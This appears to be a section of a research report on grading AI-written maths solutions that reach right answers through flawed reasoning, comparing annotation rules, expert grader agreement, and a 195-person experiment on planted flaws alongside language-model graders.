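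### Mistakes that the solution corrects

Suppose Version B has a fourth line: "Correction: 2⁴ is 16, which also leaves remainder 1." The solver has now withdrawn the false statement and repaired the argument.

A PRM800K labeller in the second phase would stop at the 19 and never reach that line. Pandit and colleagues' graders might pass the correction, but they would still fail the solution because its second step is incorrect. The rubric in *VersaPRM* allows a good step to correct an earlier mistake, but doesn't specify whether the correction redeems the solution. Graders following Wang and colleagues' instructions would pass the solution. The manual in *MR-GSM8K* and the guidelines from Kong and colleagues don't cover corrections.

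Huang and Yang mostly avoid the problem. They prompt the solver to leave failed attempts out of the detailed solution, so it should make its corrections before the checker reads the text.

How graders should treat corrections depends on the kind of text they are reading. In a raw chain of thought, trying something and fixing it is normal work, and a rule that penalised it would favour models that leave their mistakes out. In a finished proof, a retracted line is clumsy, but it doesn't mislead anyone if the retraction is clear. If the solver changes a value without saying so, as when the hypotenuse went from 16 to 13, the reader can't tell which number the argument supports. A rule that forgives corrections should therefore require the solver to make them openly.

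### The verdicts side by side

The table applies each rule to the original four versions. Where a rule labels steps, a solution passes only if no step is wrong.

| Rule | Version A | Version B | Version C | Version D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Let's Verify Step by Step* | Pass | Fail | Silent on missing reasons, so it could pass | Fail |
| Zeng and colleagues | Pass | Fail | Silent on missing reasons, so it could pass | Fail |
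| *ProcessBench* | Pass | Fail | Depends on whether the gap affects validity | Fail |
| Pandit and colleagues | Pass | Fail at steps 2 and 3 | Probably fail | Fail at steps 1 and 3 |
| Kong and colleagues | Pass | Fail, with a recoverable error | Fail, with an error that could be recoverable or fatal | Fail, with a fatal error |
| Huang and Yang | Pass | Fail, with a critical error | Justification gap, and silent on whether it is major | Fail, with a critical error |

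The rules agree on Versions A, B and D. Version B fails under all of them, even though changing one number would fix it. Wang and colleagues exempt minor errors, but they failed a very similar solution, in which a wrong decimal happened to have the right whole-number part.

The rules disagree only on Version C, which is the only flawed version without a false statement. It is easier to write a rule about false lines, because a grader can point to the line and say what it should have been. A rule about missing reasons has to describe how much a reader can supply, and most of these rules barely do that.

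### What graders see before they judge

Graders applying the same annotation rule can give different labels if they have different information. The PRM800K labellers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, because the researchers didn't want to bias them towards one method. A labeller can use the answer to confirm that Version D's result is correct, but not to check whether the rule in its first step is true.

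Zeng and colleagues gave graders reference solutions but warned them that some had faulty reasoning despite correct answers. Pandit and colleagues also provided reference solutions and stressed that other approaches could be valid. Their graders could use the internet, mathematical software and language models. A reference solution helps a grader notice an omitted case, but it can also make a gap harder to see. Someone who has just read Version A knows why the pattern in Version C continues and may supply the reason without noticing.

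Kong and colleagues showed graders the most material: the problem, the proof, sometimes an official solution, and assessments by language models, including predictions of the first wrong step. They told graders not to trust these assessments by default and to base the label on their own judgement.

Such assessments can save an expert a lot of time on a long proof, and they may draw attention to a real error. They may also prompt the grader to raise an objection they would otherwise not have raised, or to check less carefully where the models found nothing. The paper doesn't compare these labels with ones from graders who worked without the assessments, so the size of any such effect is unknown. The benchmark uses the labels to test language models, so labels biased towards the models' opinions would overstate how well they perform.

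Huang and Yang's checker is a language model that isn't given a reference answer, so it can't pass a solution merely because the final number matches. This is an advantage when looking for false-positive solutions. But their system uses the same model to solve problems and check solutions, and if the checker repeats the solver's error, there is no reference answer to compare against.

### The case for a strict rule

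A mistake that is harmless in one solution can produce a wrong answer when the working is reused. If someone uses Version B to find the remainder when 2¹⁰⁰ is divided by 5, the 19 leads to an answer of 4. The correct remainder is 1, because 16 leaves 1 when divided by 5. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model's working is safe to reuse has good reason to fail the original.

A strict rule also removes some difficult judgements, because graders who must report every false line don't have to decide whether it was important or imagine how the solution would have gone without it. This makes the rule easier to explain and its labels easier to check, at least for false statements. Pandit and colleagues justify their rule by analogy with competitions, where a solution has to be entirely correct to earn full marks.

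In a system that revises its own work, a needless objection usually does less harm than a missed error. Huang and Yang's solver can resolve a needless objection by adding a sentence, whereas a missed critical error may end up in the final proof. They accept a solution only after it passes five checks in a row. They say that when the checker reports a critical error, the passage almost always needs some revision, even if the error isn't really critical. This is their impression from long use, and they have no figures for it.

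### The case for a lenient rule

No written proof justifies everything, so even a strict rule must allow some gaps, and strict graders don't all allow the same ones. Kong and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, as a judge of their proofs. It rejected 95 that the experts had passed, and 94 of those rejections were for trivial matters such as a conventional omission, an equivalent formulation or a harmless choice of notation. The experts had accepted these even though their rule fails a proof for a single recoverable error.

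Trying to remove human judgement can create new problems. In one example in *LeanPRM*, a proof uses the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ. The mathematics is sound, but the translation into Lean named the theorem in a form that the software didn't accept, and the step was labelled "theorem misapplication". The same fact solves the 2¹⁰⁰ problem in one line, since 4 − 1 divides 4⁵⁰ − 1⁵⁰. It would be unfair for a student who gave that proof to lose marks because of how the translator named the theorem.

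The stronger argument for leniency is that strict labels lose information. Version B shows that the solver understands the method and miscalculated once, while Version D shows that the solver doesn't understand remainders of powers. If a false-positive rate counts the two equally, a developer can't tell from it which problem a model has, and each would need a different remedy.

The loss of information also affects graders' scores. GPT-5.5 accepted 112 proofs in which experts found at least one error. In 11 of these, the error it missed was a citation of the wrong earlier step in an otherwise correct mathematical statement. Most mathematicians would correct the reference and pass the proof. If those 11 proofs had no other errors, a rule that excused recoverable errors would eliminate about a tenth of the model's false acceptances.

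The four versions show how large the effect can be. Suppose a grader forgives arithmetic errors but insists on reasons, so she passes A and B and fails C and D.

| Which versions the key passes | Grader's accuracy |
|---|---|
| A and B, excusing slips only | 4 out of 4 |
| A only, excusing nothing | 3 out of 4 |
| A, B and C, excusing slips and gaps | 3 out of 4 |
| A and C, excusing gaps only | 2 out of 4 |
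| All four, as under an answer key | 2 out of 4 |

Her verdicts are the same in every row. She looks perfect against a key with the same standards and no better than chance against one with the opposite priorities, although every key except the answer key marks Version D wrong, as she does.

For most audits, the best compromise is to record every fault and decide later which ones count. Graders would note whether each fault is a false statement or a missing reason, and judge whether a small repair would fix it. Researchers could then report one rate that counts every fault and another that counts only the serious ones. The labels that Kong and colleagues collected already allow part of this, since they list recoverable and fatal errors separately. This approach takes more work than stopping at the first error, because someone has to read every proof at least as far as the first fatal error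 and classify the faults they find. Two competent graders are most likely to disagree on that classification.

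## How far expert graders agree on the same solution

A process key's reliability depends on the people who made it. DeepMind's two readers had passed a screening test, yet on solutions with right answers their agreement was only modestly better than chance. They were paid annotators marking school problems, and professional mathematicians might agree more closely. If so, a second panel with the same qualifications and the same rule would produce nearly the same key. Otherwise, a grader's measured accuracy depends partly on which experts the experimenter recruited.

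### One calculus proof and 109 mathematicians

In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (2013), Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues asked 109 research-active mathematicians whether a purported proof in undergraduate calculus was valid. The mathematicians disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the proof, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it.

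The researchers also showed people who had accepted the proof a reason that other mathematicians had given for rejecting it. Most kept their verdict. It seems more likely that they didn't think the objection was serious enough to invalidate the proof than that they were reluctant to back down, though some may have been. If they had overlooked a fault, many should have changed their minds once someone pointed it out.

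Inglis and colleagues conclude that mathematicians today have no single standard of validity. One proof is limited evidence for such a broad claim, and the philosopher Marcus Giaquinto (2016), in the abstract of a seminar talk, denies that the data support it. People can share a standard and still apply it differently.

A later study, *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof* (Weber and Czocher, 2019), found more agreement. In it, 94 mathematicians judged five arguments. There was a strong consensus that typical proofs using standard methods were valid. The mathematicians disagreed about whether a visual argument and a computer-assisted one counted as proofs, and knew that many colleagues might not share their view.

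The two studies are compatible if mathematicians agree about ordinary proofs and disagree about borderline ones. But experts could agree that good proofs are good and still not reliably recognise a false-positive solution, which usually looks like an ordinary proof but contains a flaw.

### The same gap from a colleague and from a student

Even a single grader may not apply the same standard every time. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, Davies, Miller and Infante (2021) reanalysed interviews from a 2018 study by Miller, Infante and Weber of nine mathematicians at one American university. The interviews used three propositions, each with a complete proof and an abbreviated one that left out details such as the definition of a new variable.

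One of the propositions is that there are 100 consecutive whole numbers with no primes among them. The proof uses the numbers from 101! + 2 to 101! + 101, where 101! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to 101. Every j from 2 to 101 divides both 101! and itself, so it also divides 101! + j, which therefore isn't prime.

The interviewers presented each abbreviated proof first as a colleague's lecture material and later as a student's work. Most of the mathematicians accepted it from the colleague but were more critical when it came from the student. Five said the gaps weren't much of a problem in a colleague's proof, and one of them thought a similar gap in a textbook would be good for students because they would have to work out the missing reason. Another would have accepted the abbreviated proof about primes from a student of real analysis but was less happy with it from someone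 on an introductory proof course.

The mathematicians also marked the student versions out of ten. Their comments show that how much they deducted for a gap depended on what the course was meant to teach, what the lecturer had told students to include, and whether the work was homework or an exam. These marks therefore partly measure whether the student has learned something rather than whether the argument is valid.

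The sample was small, with only nine people from one university. They also saw the colleague's version first every time, so some of the extra criticism may have come from reading the proof a second time. Still, one mathematician said she had read the colleague's proof on the assumption that it was correct. An AI solution has no such author, so each grader has to imagine one. A grader who treats the model as an exam candidate will probably deduct more for a gap than one who treats it as a colleague sketching an idea.

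### Whether a fault exists and whether it matters

Two graders can disagree because one saw a fault that the other missed, or because both saw the same fault but disagreed about how serious it was. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into an automatic checker. The first stage proposes possible errors in a solution, and the second labels each one as not real, real but minor, or substantial. The checker rejects a solution only for a substantial error.

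The checker was run on 11 OpenAI preprints that claimed to solve important mathematical problems. It reported nontrivial mistakes in all 11, and human experts confirmed them, but the main conclusions remained valid after revision. Two referees could therefore agree about every mistake in such a paper and still disagree about whether the original version should have passed.

The two kinds of disagreement need different remedies. A grader who overlooked the line 2⁴ = 19 in Version B will normally agree that it is wrong when someone points it out. Rereading Version C won't settle whether a solver may leave a simple pattern unexplained, because both graders already know the explanation is missing. The mathematicians who stood by their verdicts on the calculus proof probably had this second kind of disagreement.

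Graders tend to disagree more often about how serious a flaw is when the rules are lenient. For example, two graders for *The Open Proof Corpus* could find the same omissions in a proof but disagree about whether those omissions exceeded the limit in the corpus's guidelines.

### Exam answers marked twice

A detailed marking scheme can settle in advance how much many parts of a solution should count. For *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 handwritten answers by high-school students to 14 exam problems, and experts marked them with a step-by-step scheme. A second evaluator then marked 50 randomly chosen answers without seeing the first marks. The two sets of marks matched exactly on 41 of the 50 answers (82%) and never differed by two points or more.

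The other nine scores must have differed by one point each, since nine squared differences of 1, divided by 50 answers, give the paper's mean squared error of 0.18. These disagreements are small, as the full score in the paper's examples is 14. But with only 50 answers, the 95% confidence interval for exact agreement runs from about 69% to 90%, and as many as 7% of all answers might get scores two or more points apart.

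The 82% doesn't carry over to pass-or-fail grading. If only full marks count as a pass, scores of 13 and 14 give opposite verdicts, but scores of 5 and 6 are both fails. So how often the two markers would agree on whether an answer was fully correct depends on how many of their one-point differences were between 13 and 14.

Four language models marked the same student answers, along with 224 answers that other models had written in the style of students. Experts marked those 224 answers by the same process they used for the student answers.

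| Grader | Same score as the expert, student answers | Two or more points away, student answers | Same score, model-written answers | Two or more points away, model-written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human (50 answers) | 82.0% | 0% | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% | 57.8% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% | 67.6% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% | 51.6% | 26.9% |
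| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% | 37.4% | 43.4% |

The models did worse on real students' work, but even on model-written answers none came close to the agreement between the two humans.

Mao and colleagues examined the 64 student answers on which Gemini 3 Pro's score differed from the expert's by at least two points. In 26 cases the disagreement was about how heavily to penalise a mistake, in 20 about gaps in logic, and in 18 about omitted steps or unusual presentation. Gemini was typically more lenient, tending to give credit for work that followed from an error and to forgive missing conditions that the human markers penalised.

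In one case, a student replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x. Gemini identified the error but gave generous credit for the later work on the wrong function, awarding 11 out of 14, while the expert awarded 2. In another, a student had to prove that a sequence is geometric (each term is a fixed multiple of the one before) but checked only the first three terms. Gemini flagged this and took off one point. After also deducting for an error in the second part, it gave 10 out of 14, while the expert gave 5.

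In a triangle problem, Gemini filled in the missing work itself. The student had an angle of 60° opposite a side of 3, knew that the other two sides a and c added up to 6, and wrote that by the law of cosines all three sides were 3. That is correct, and the missing algebra is short. The law gives

9 = a² + c² − ac = (a + c)² − 3ac = 36 − 3ac,

so ac = 9, and two numbers with a sum of 6 and a product of 9 must both be 3. Gemini took the student to have done this and gave full marks. The expert gave 9 out of 14, for this omission and for others, such as not explaining why one of the conditions on offer had to be ruled out.

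Gemini had found the main error in the first two cases, so the paper is right to blame Gemini's scoring more than its error detection. Whether the expert's scoring was better depends partly on marking policy. An examiner who allows credit for an error carried forward might well give the first student more than 2. The team also corrected some teachers' marks that it considered unreasonable before finalising the benchmark, so the original expert marks were also open to dispute.

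### Research proofs and the inconclusive verdict

Research mathematics has no standard marking scheme, and few people can judge a given proof. First Proof, a project organised by mathematicians, tests AI systems on research-level problems. For *RMA*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) recruited mathematicians to review AI solutions to its first two batches of ten problems. The team had built one of the competing systems, also called RMA, but the reviewers didn't know which system had written each solution.

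At least three experts independently judged each solution. For the first batch, they chose from three labels. "Correct" meant that the solution established the result with no substantive error or unresolved gap. "Incorrect" covered errors, unproved essential claims and failures to answer the question. "Inconclusive" meant that the solution had a gap that might be repairable, or a step that the expert couldn't confidently judge. The final verdict was "correct" or "incorrect" only if all the experts chose that label, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

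| System | Correct | Inconclusive | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMA, built on Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Aletheia (released only six solutions) | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2R | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The experts unanimously rejected 33 of the 56 solutions, including everything from the two Deep Research tools. Seven solutions were inconclusive, which is 12.5% of the total but 30% of the 23 that the experts did not unanimously reject. The treatment of inconclusive solutions matters most for GPT-5.2R, which solved three problems if they count as failures and seven if they count as successes.

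The middle category, "inconclusive", also covers two different situations. All three experts may share a doubt about the proof and choose "inconclusive", or two may choose "correct" and one "incorrect", in which case somebody may have missed an error. Because the experts worked independently, one who found a fatal error could not show it to the others, so a proof with a demonstrable error could still be rated inconclusive.

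Unanimity also becomes harder to reach as a panel grows. Suppose each expert has a 90% chance of calling a sound proof correct, independently of the others. Three experts will all do so with probability 0.9³ ≈ 73%, and five with probability 0.9⁵ ≈ 59%. Adding experts should make a panel's verdicts more trustworthy, but if the panel must be unanimous, it also makes more of those verdicts inconclusive.

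For the second batch, Zhao and colleagues dropped the middle label. A solution passed if it was flawless or needed only minor revisions, and failed if it needed a major one. This gives every system a definite score, but experts still have to decide whether each borderline proof passes. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reported the project's own results for this batch, giving the best model's score as "six or seven of the 10" basically right. That range is more informative than either number if some of the proofs were borderline.

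### Turning split votes into a key

To compare the ways of handling disagreement, suppose three experts each pass or fail the same 100 solutions, all with right answers. They unanimously pass 60 and unanimously fail 20. They split on the other 20, with 12 getting two passes and one fail, and 8 getting one pass and two fails.

| Method | Treatment of the 20 split votes | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
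| Majority vote | 12 pass and 8 fail | 28% |
| Discarding | All 20 leave the test set | 20/80 = 25% |
| Third category | Reported separately as unresolved | 20%, with another 20% unresolved |
| Adjudication | Someone reviews each dispute and decides | Anywhere from 20% to 40% |
| Graded score | Each counts as one-third or two-thirds flawed | 29% |

None of these figures is the true rate. Majority vote is simple, but it treats a 2–1 verdict the same as a unanimous one. Graded scores keep that difference, but they can't be used directly as a pass-or-fail key. Adjudication is the best way to find an overlooked error, but when graders disagree about how much a gap in the reasoning matters, it replaces their three opinions with the adjudicator's.

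*LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 3,595 model-written solutions to logic and science problems, combined several of these methods. As in *ProcessBench*, annotators named the first wrong step or said there was none. When three annotators disagreed, each saw the others' answers and reasons and could accept them or write a rebuttal. In a second round, they read the rebuttals and decided whether to change their answers. The majority answer then became the label, and the team discarded the solution if all three answers still differed.

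After this process, the annotators were unanimous on about four-fifths of the solutions that remained. (The nine subject areas average 81%. The paper's overall figure of 76.4% doesn't fit them, since the areas are nearly equal in size.)

Exchanging reasons is a sensible way to catch overlooked errors, because an annotator can check a specific objection. But it also makes any later agreement weaker evidence that the verdict is right. Three annotators who reach the same verdict separately have confirmed it three times, but if two of them changed their verdicts after reading the third's comments, they may only have deferred to a confident colleague.

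The team also discarded any solution that had a wrong final answer but in which the annotators found no wrong step. Valid reasoning doesn't normally lead to a wrong answer, so the annotators had probably missed something. This check works only on wrong answers. If annotators miss a flaw in a solution with a right answer, nothing in the data reveals the mistake, so undetected labelling errors are most likely to remain in false-positive solutions. In total, the team discarded about 15% of the material.

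### How discarding disputes flatters graders

Removing disputed solutions makes the graders being tested look more accurate. Suppose two new graders mark the same 100 solutions, and the experimenter scores their marks against the experts' majority verdicts.

| | 80 unanimous solutions | 20 split solutions | Accuracy on all 100 | Accuracy after discarding the split solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
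| Grader A | 76 right | 10 right | 86% | 95% |
| Grader B | 72 right | 16 right | 88% | 90% |

Grader A's accuracy rises by nine percentage points, although her marking hasn't changed. She also overtakes Grader B, who was slightly ahead on the full set because he matched the majority more often on the hard cases, which the smaller test leaves out.

Discarding the solutions that split a panel of experts tends to remove those with subtle faults, and a test of careful grading should include right answers built on such faults. Discarding them is still defensible, because it seems harsh to call a grader wrong for siding with one expert against two, and a label that would change with a different panel adds noise to everyone's score. An experimenter who discards them should report how many there were and give the accuracy with and without them.

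### Why agreement limits measured accuracy

A grader can lose marks because the key is wrong. Suppose that two experts each give the right pass-or-fail verdict 95% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%.

If two experts each mark solutions correct or incorrect with 95% accuracy, and their errors are independent, the second scores only 90.5% when the first's verdicts are used as the key. A grader who never made a mistake would score 95%. This key can show that a grader scoring 70% has a problem, but it can't show whether a grader scoring 96% is better than one scoring 94%.

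Mao and colleagues call the agreement between their two human markers a ceiling, but a grader can score above such a ceiling by making the same mistakes as the key. In the pass-or-fail example, a model that imitated the first expert perfectly would score 100%, five points more than the grader who was always right. Agreement between experts is therefore a practical limit for graders who work independently of the key. A higher score could mean that the grader is very good or that it has learned the habits of whoever wrote the key.

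Using more experts raises the limit. With three independent experts who are each right 95% of the time, the chance that at least two are wrong about the same solution is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%.

But the calculation depends heavily on the experts judging independently. Experts who have similar training, or who have just read the same reference solution, tend to overlook the same things. They may also share a standard that others would reject. A panel of applied mathematicians would have been more likely to pass the calculus proof than a panel of pure mathematicians, and each panel could have reported a clear majority.

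Reviewers can all agree and still be wrong. Nie and colleagues report that their checker found a mistake in an early version of a paper proving the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years. Human reviewers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed it. This one correct objection showed that the early version needed repair, however many reviewers had approved it.

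Votes are more meaningful when all the experts have seen the fault and disagree only about how serious it is. If seven out of ten would accept a gap, their votes show how much explanation mathematicians expect, and checking whether the step is true would not settle the disagreement. If the answer key records the reason for each rejection as well as the vote, an experimenter can tell these disagreements from overlooked errors, and can check the errors before scoring anyone against the key.

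## An experiment with 195 people grading right answers with broken reasoning

Experts who look for flaws in a solution will miss some and disagree about others. An experimenter can partly avoid this problem by breaking a sound solution on purpose, because she then knows where the flaw is before anyone grades it. Sun and colleagues made the test set in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* this way. They called it VAIR, for "valid answer, invalid reasoning", and used it to test language models and had 195 members of the public grade part of it.

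### Four ways to break a solution

The set contains 1,001 flawed solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and ProcessBench. The team gave each solution one of four flaws and checked the results by hand.

- For a missing premise (258 solutions), they deleted a fact from the question and left the solution alone, so the solution uses information that the question no longer gives.
- For a missing step (228), they deleted an essential step. In one problem, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and then 15 miles before the end. The solution subtracts 20 from 60 to get 40, then states that he rode 25 miles between the stops. The line 40 − 15 = 25 is gone.
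- For shuffled steps (259), they put the lines in random order. One solution opens with 22 + 11 = 33 and only later shows where the 22 and the 11 come from.
- For circular reasoning (256), they had Google's Gemini 3 Flash write a solution that asserts the answer without deriving it. The sample they showed the model solves 3x − 5 = 7 by announcing that x must be 4 "to maintain algebraic harmony".

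Strictly speaking, the missing-premise solutions are not false-positive solutions. Without the missing fact, the problem can't be solved, and the correct response is to say so. The final number is right only for the original question.

The test also includes two control sets. One pairs the original problems with their reference solutions, which have sound reasoning and right answers. The other contains solutions in which Gemini 3 Flash deliberately made an error and reached a wrong answer. The correct grades for both control sets are the same under the answer key and the process key, so a grader who looked only at the final number could score 100% on them. The two keys differ only on the VAIR solutions.

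### What counted as a rejection

Graders gave each solution a whole-number mark from 0 to 3, using a rubric and six marked examples. The team then counted a 3 as a pass and anything lower as a rejection.

This threshold is lenient for graders of flawed solutions, because someone who noticed a fault, thought it trivial and took off one point gets the same credit as someone who gave 0. But it is harsh for graders of sound solutions, since taking off one point for untidy working counts as a false rejection.

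It also affects what a guesser would score. A person who picked one of the four marks at random would reject three-quarters of all solutions, and so would correctly judge 75% of the flawed ones and 25% of the sound ones. The rejection rate for flawed solutions therefore means very little without the rejection rate for sound ones.

### Who the graders were

The team recruited adults in the United States through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Participants were 21 to 78 years old, and all had at least a secondary education. For this part of the study, the team used 60 problems from GSM8K to make 240 items: 60 problems to solve, 60 sound solutions, 60 wrong-answer solutions and 60 VAIR solutions.

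Each participant solved three problems and graded nine solutions, three of each kind. Each of the twelve items used a different problem, so nobody could recognise a problem while grading that they had already solved. Half the participants solved first and half graded first, so that tiredness would not affect one task more than the other.

Participants earned $10, plus $0.10 for each item they got right, up to $1.20 for all twelve. The median participant took about 38 minutes. Participants could use calculators but not AI, and the team disabled copying and pasting to make cheating harder.

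### What people caught

| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Solving the problem | 80.8% |
| Grading a sound solution | 83.1% |
| Grading a flawed solution with a wrong answer | 80.3% |
| Grading a flawed solution with a right answer (VAIR) | 74.5% |

Sun and colleagues emphasise the gap of 6.3 percentage points between the first row and the last, which they take to mean that people are only slightly worse at judging reasoning than at producing it. The comparison is shaky because someone who guessed would solve almost none of the problems but could reject most of the flawed solutions.

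The last two rows are a better comparison, because the right verdict in both is a rejection. People rejected 80.3% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers and 74.5% of those with right answers. The difference is statistically significant at the 5% level. However, the test treats all the judgements as independent, when each participant graded three solutions of each kind and each solution went to about ten participants, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks.

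The average of 74.5% hides one bad result. When the flaw was a missing step, accuracy was close to chance, which for a pass-or-fail verdict means 50%. Suppose that it was exactly 50% and that the four flaws were equally common among the 60 items. Then accuracy on the other three must have averaged

(4 × 74.5 − 50)/3 ≈ 83%,

about the same as on the controls. On those assumptions, missing steps account for the whole shortfall.

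The same participants rejected only 16.9% of the sound solutions. If they rejected about half of the solutions with a missing step, then removing the step roughly tripled the rejection rate. This suggests that they weren't just guessing, even though they scored close to chance. Many evidently reacted to the gap, and about as many gave full marks.

### Models and the pull of a right answer

The language models did much better than people on the controls. They gave full marks to between 90.5% and 96.6% of the sound solutions and to at most 2.6% of those with wrong answers. Their results on VAIR varied widely. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gave full marks to 16.6% of the flawed solutions, Gemini 3.1 Pro to 21.1%, GPT-5 to 48.4% and OpenAI's older o1 to 74.8%. People gave full marks to 25.5%.

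People graded only solutions to school word problems, whereas the models graded all 1,001 solutions, including those to the harder MATH problems, where the models tended to do worse. This may partly explain why people look better than most of the models.

Sun and colleagues think the models often work out the answer themselves, see that it matches, and then grade the steps leniently. GPT-5.4's notes on the shuffled solution fit this description. The model first confirmed that the final answer was correct, then recalculated every value, remarked that the order was "not ideal", and gave a 3.

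To test whether the right answer led models to pass flawed solutions, the team experimented on four open models. They took flawed solutions that a model had passed and raised the final answer by one. They recorded the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it reads) at the altered answer, then inserted them while the model read the original solution. This changed the verdict to a rejection in 52% to 86% of cases, depending on the model. Changing the written number instead had a similar effect.

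This is good evidence that the right answer helped these solutions get accepted. It is weaker evidence that the models would have checked the steps properly without it, since a wrong answer is enough reason to reject a solution. In one example from the paper, the model originally accepted a pompous, empty simplification of an algebraic expression. After the intervention it rejected the same solution, but only because of a wrong coefficient in the answer, and it still identified no fault in the reasoning.

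Nobody ran the equivalent experiment on the human participants. The solutions with wrong answers contained different kinds of fault from the VAIR solutions, so the faults, rather than the answers, could explain the six-point difference. Showing people the same flawed solution with either the right answer or the right answer plus one would separate the two effects.

### How much the key changes a grader's score

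With VAIR, we can calculate how much a grader's measured accuracy depends on the key. A batch of solutions divides into three groups: a share s that are sound, a share w with wrong answers, and a share q that are false positives. Graders pass a sound solution with probability a, reject a wrong answer with probability b, and reject a false positive with probability d.

The process key counts a rejection of a false-positive solution as correct, while the answer key counts a pass as correct. So

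accuracy under the process key = sa + wb + qd,

accuracy under the answer key = sa + wb + q(1 − d).

The first two terms are the same in both lines, because the keys agree about those solutions. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

q(2d − 1).

Graders score higher under the process key than under the answer key if they reject more than half of the false positives, and lower if they reject fewer. In the example at the beginning of the report, where two graders marked 200 solutions, q was 0.15, so the careful reader (d = 1) scored 15 points higher under the process key and the one who only compared answers (d = 0) scored 15 points lower.

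To get q from a false-positive rate, multiply the rate by the share of solutions with right answers.

Now take an equal mix of the three sets that people graded, so that q is one-third. The following figures are arithmetic from the published accuracies, not results that Sun and colleagues report. Under the process key, accuracy is

(83.1 + 80.3 + 74.5)/3 ≈ 79%.

Under the answer key, the last term becomes 100 − 74.5 = 25.5, and accuracy is

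(83.1 + 80.3 + 25.5)/3 ≈ 63%.

The difference is about 16 points, as the formula predicts: (2 × 0.745 − 1)/3 ≈ 0.163. A paper could report the same marks as either 79% or 63%.

The key can also determine who scores higher. The following comparison applies the same arithmetic to o1 and uses the range of the models' results on the controls.

| Grader | Accuracy under the process key | Accuracy under the answer key |
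|---|---|---|
| 195 participants | 79% | 63% |
| o1 | 71% to 74% | 88% to 90% |

The participants graded easier problems than o1 did, so we can't tell from the table whether people or o1 grade better. But the table shows that an experimenter with only an answer key would report a large lead for a model that gave full marks to three-quarters of the broken solutions.

An equal mix is an extreme case, because half of its right answers are false positives. *ProcessBench* found a false-positive rate of 3.5% on GSM8K. In a batch where three-quarters of the answers were right, that would make q about 2.6%, and changing the key would move the participants' accuracy by 1.3 points. Across all of *ProcessBench*, q is about 15%, and the shift would be 7.5 points. An answer key therefore distorts measured accuracy much more on hard problems than on easy ones.

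If the answer key treats "unsolvable" as the right answer to the altered questions, the missing-premise solutions are wrong under both keys and no longer belong in q. If they make up a quarter of the VAIR items and people rejected them at the average rate, q falls from a third to a quarter, and accuracy under the answer key is about 67% instead of 63%.

Which key is fair depends on what people were asked to do. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), participants saw maths questions with an AI's answer, sometimes accompanied by an explanation, and decided whether the answer was correct. An answer key is fair there, because a participant who accepted a right answer after reading a bad explanation did what the instructions asked. Sun and colleagues' rubric penalises faulty reasoning, so an answer key would penalise people for following it.

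### When graders split evenly on a gap

When d is close to one-half, 2d − 1 is close to zero, so changing the label on a group of solutions hardly affects overall accuracy, however large the group is. This matters for missing steps, because annotation rules differ most over them and people rejected about half of the solutions that had them.

In a hypothetical sample of 1,200 solutions, 400 from each set, 100 of the VAIR solutions have a missing step. Graders reject 50 of those 100 and otherwise behave as the participants did. One experimenter uses a strict rule that counts a missing step as a flaw, while another uses a lenient rule that counts those 100 solutions as correct.

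| | Missing step counts as a flaw | Missing step allowed |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptances | 181 of 800 flawed solutions (23%) | 131 of 700 flawed solutions (19%) |
| False rejections | 68 of 400 correct solutions (17%) | 118 of 500 correct solutions (24%) |
| Overall accuracy | 951 of 1,200 (79%) | 951 of 1,200 (79%) |

Under the strict rule, the 50 graders' passes on missing steps are false acceptances. The lenient rule makes those passes correct but turns the 50 rejections into false rejections, and the total number of mistakes stays at 249.

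The result doesn't depend on a rejection rate of exactly 50%. If graders rejected 60 of the 100, switching to the lenient rule would lower overall accuracy by 20 solutions in 1,200, or 1.7 percentage points.

The strict and lenient rules for treating gaps give the same accuracy, but they would lead to opposite decisions about whether to train graders to be tougher. Under the strict rule, these graders seem slightly too trusting, because their false acceptance rate is higher than their false rejection rate, while under the lenient rule they seem too severe. Experiments of this kind should therefore report both error rates as well as total accuracy.

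### Planted flaws and easy problems

Planting flaws makes the process key more reliable but the flaws less realistic. The solutions with missing or shuffled steps contain only true lines. None of the four methods produces a false calculation that happens to give the right result, like 2⁴ = 19 in Version B, or an invented rule like the one in Version D, so VAIR provides little evidence of how often people would catch those.

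The circular solutions may also have been too easy to spot. The team told Gemini to write in a confident academic tone and use fancy words to hide the lack of logic, but a page of such language about a fundraising problem looks suspicious before anyone checks the maths.

Gemini also wrote the solutions with wrong answers, so style could have given those away too. Sun and colleagues checked this for five models by generating 240 new wrong-answer solutions that imitated the style of the reference solutions. The models still rejected between 89% and nearly 100% of them. This mostly rules out style as the explanation for the models' rejections, but the check didn't test whether people relied on it.

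The average also depends on how many solutions had each flaw, which the experimenters chose. If half of the flawed solutions had a missing step, and people rejected 50% of those and 83% of the rest, their accuracy would fall from 74.5% to about 66%. Studies of naturally occurring flaws suggest that leaps and unjustified claims are common, so graders' accuracy on real model output may be closer to 66%.

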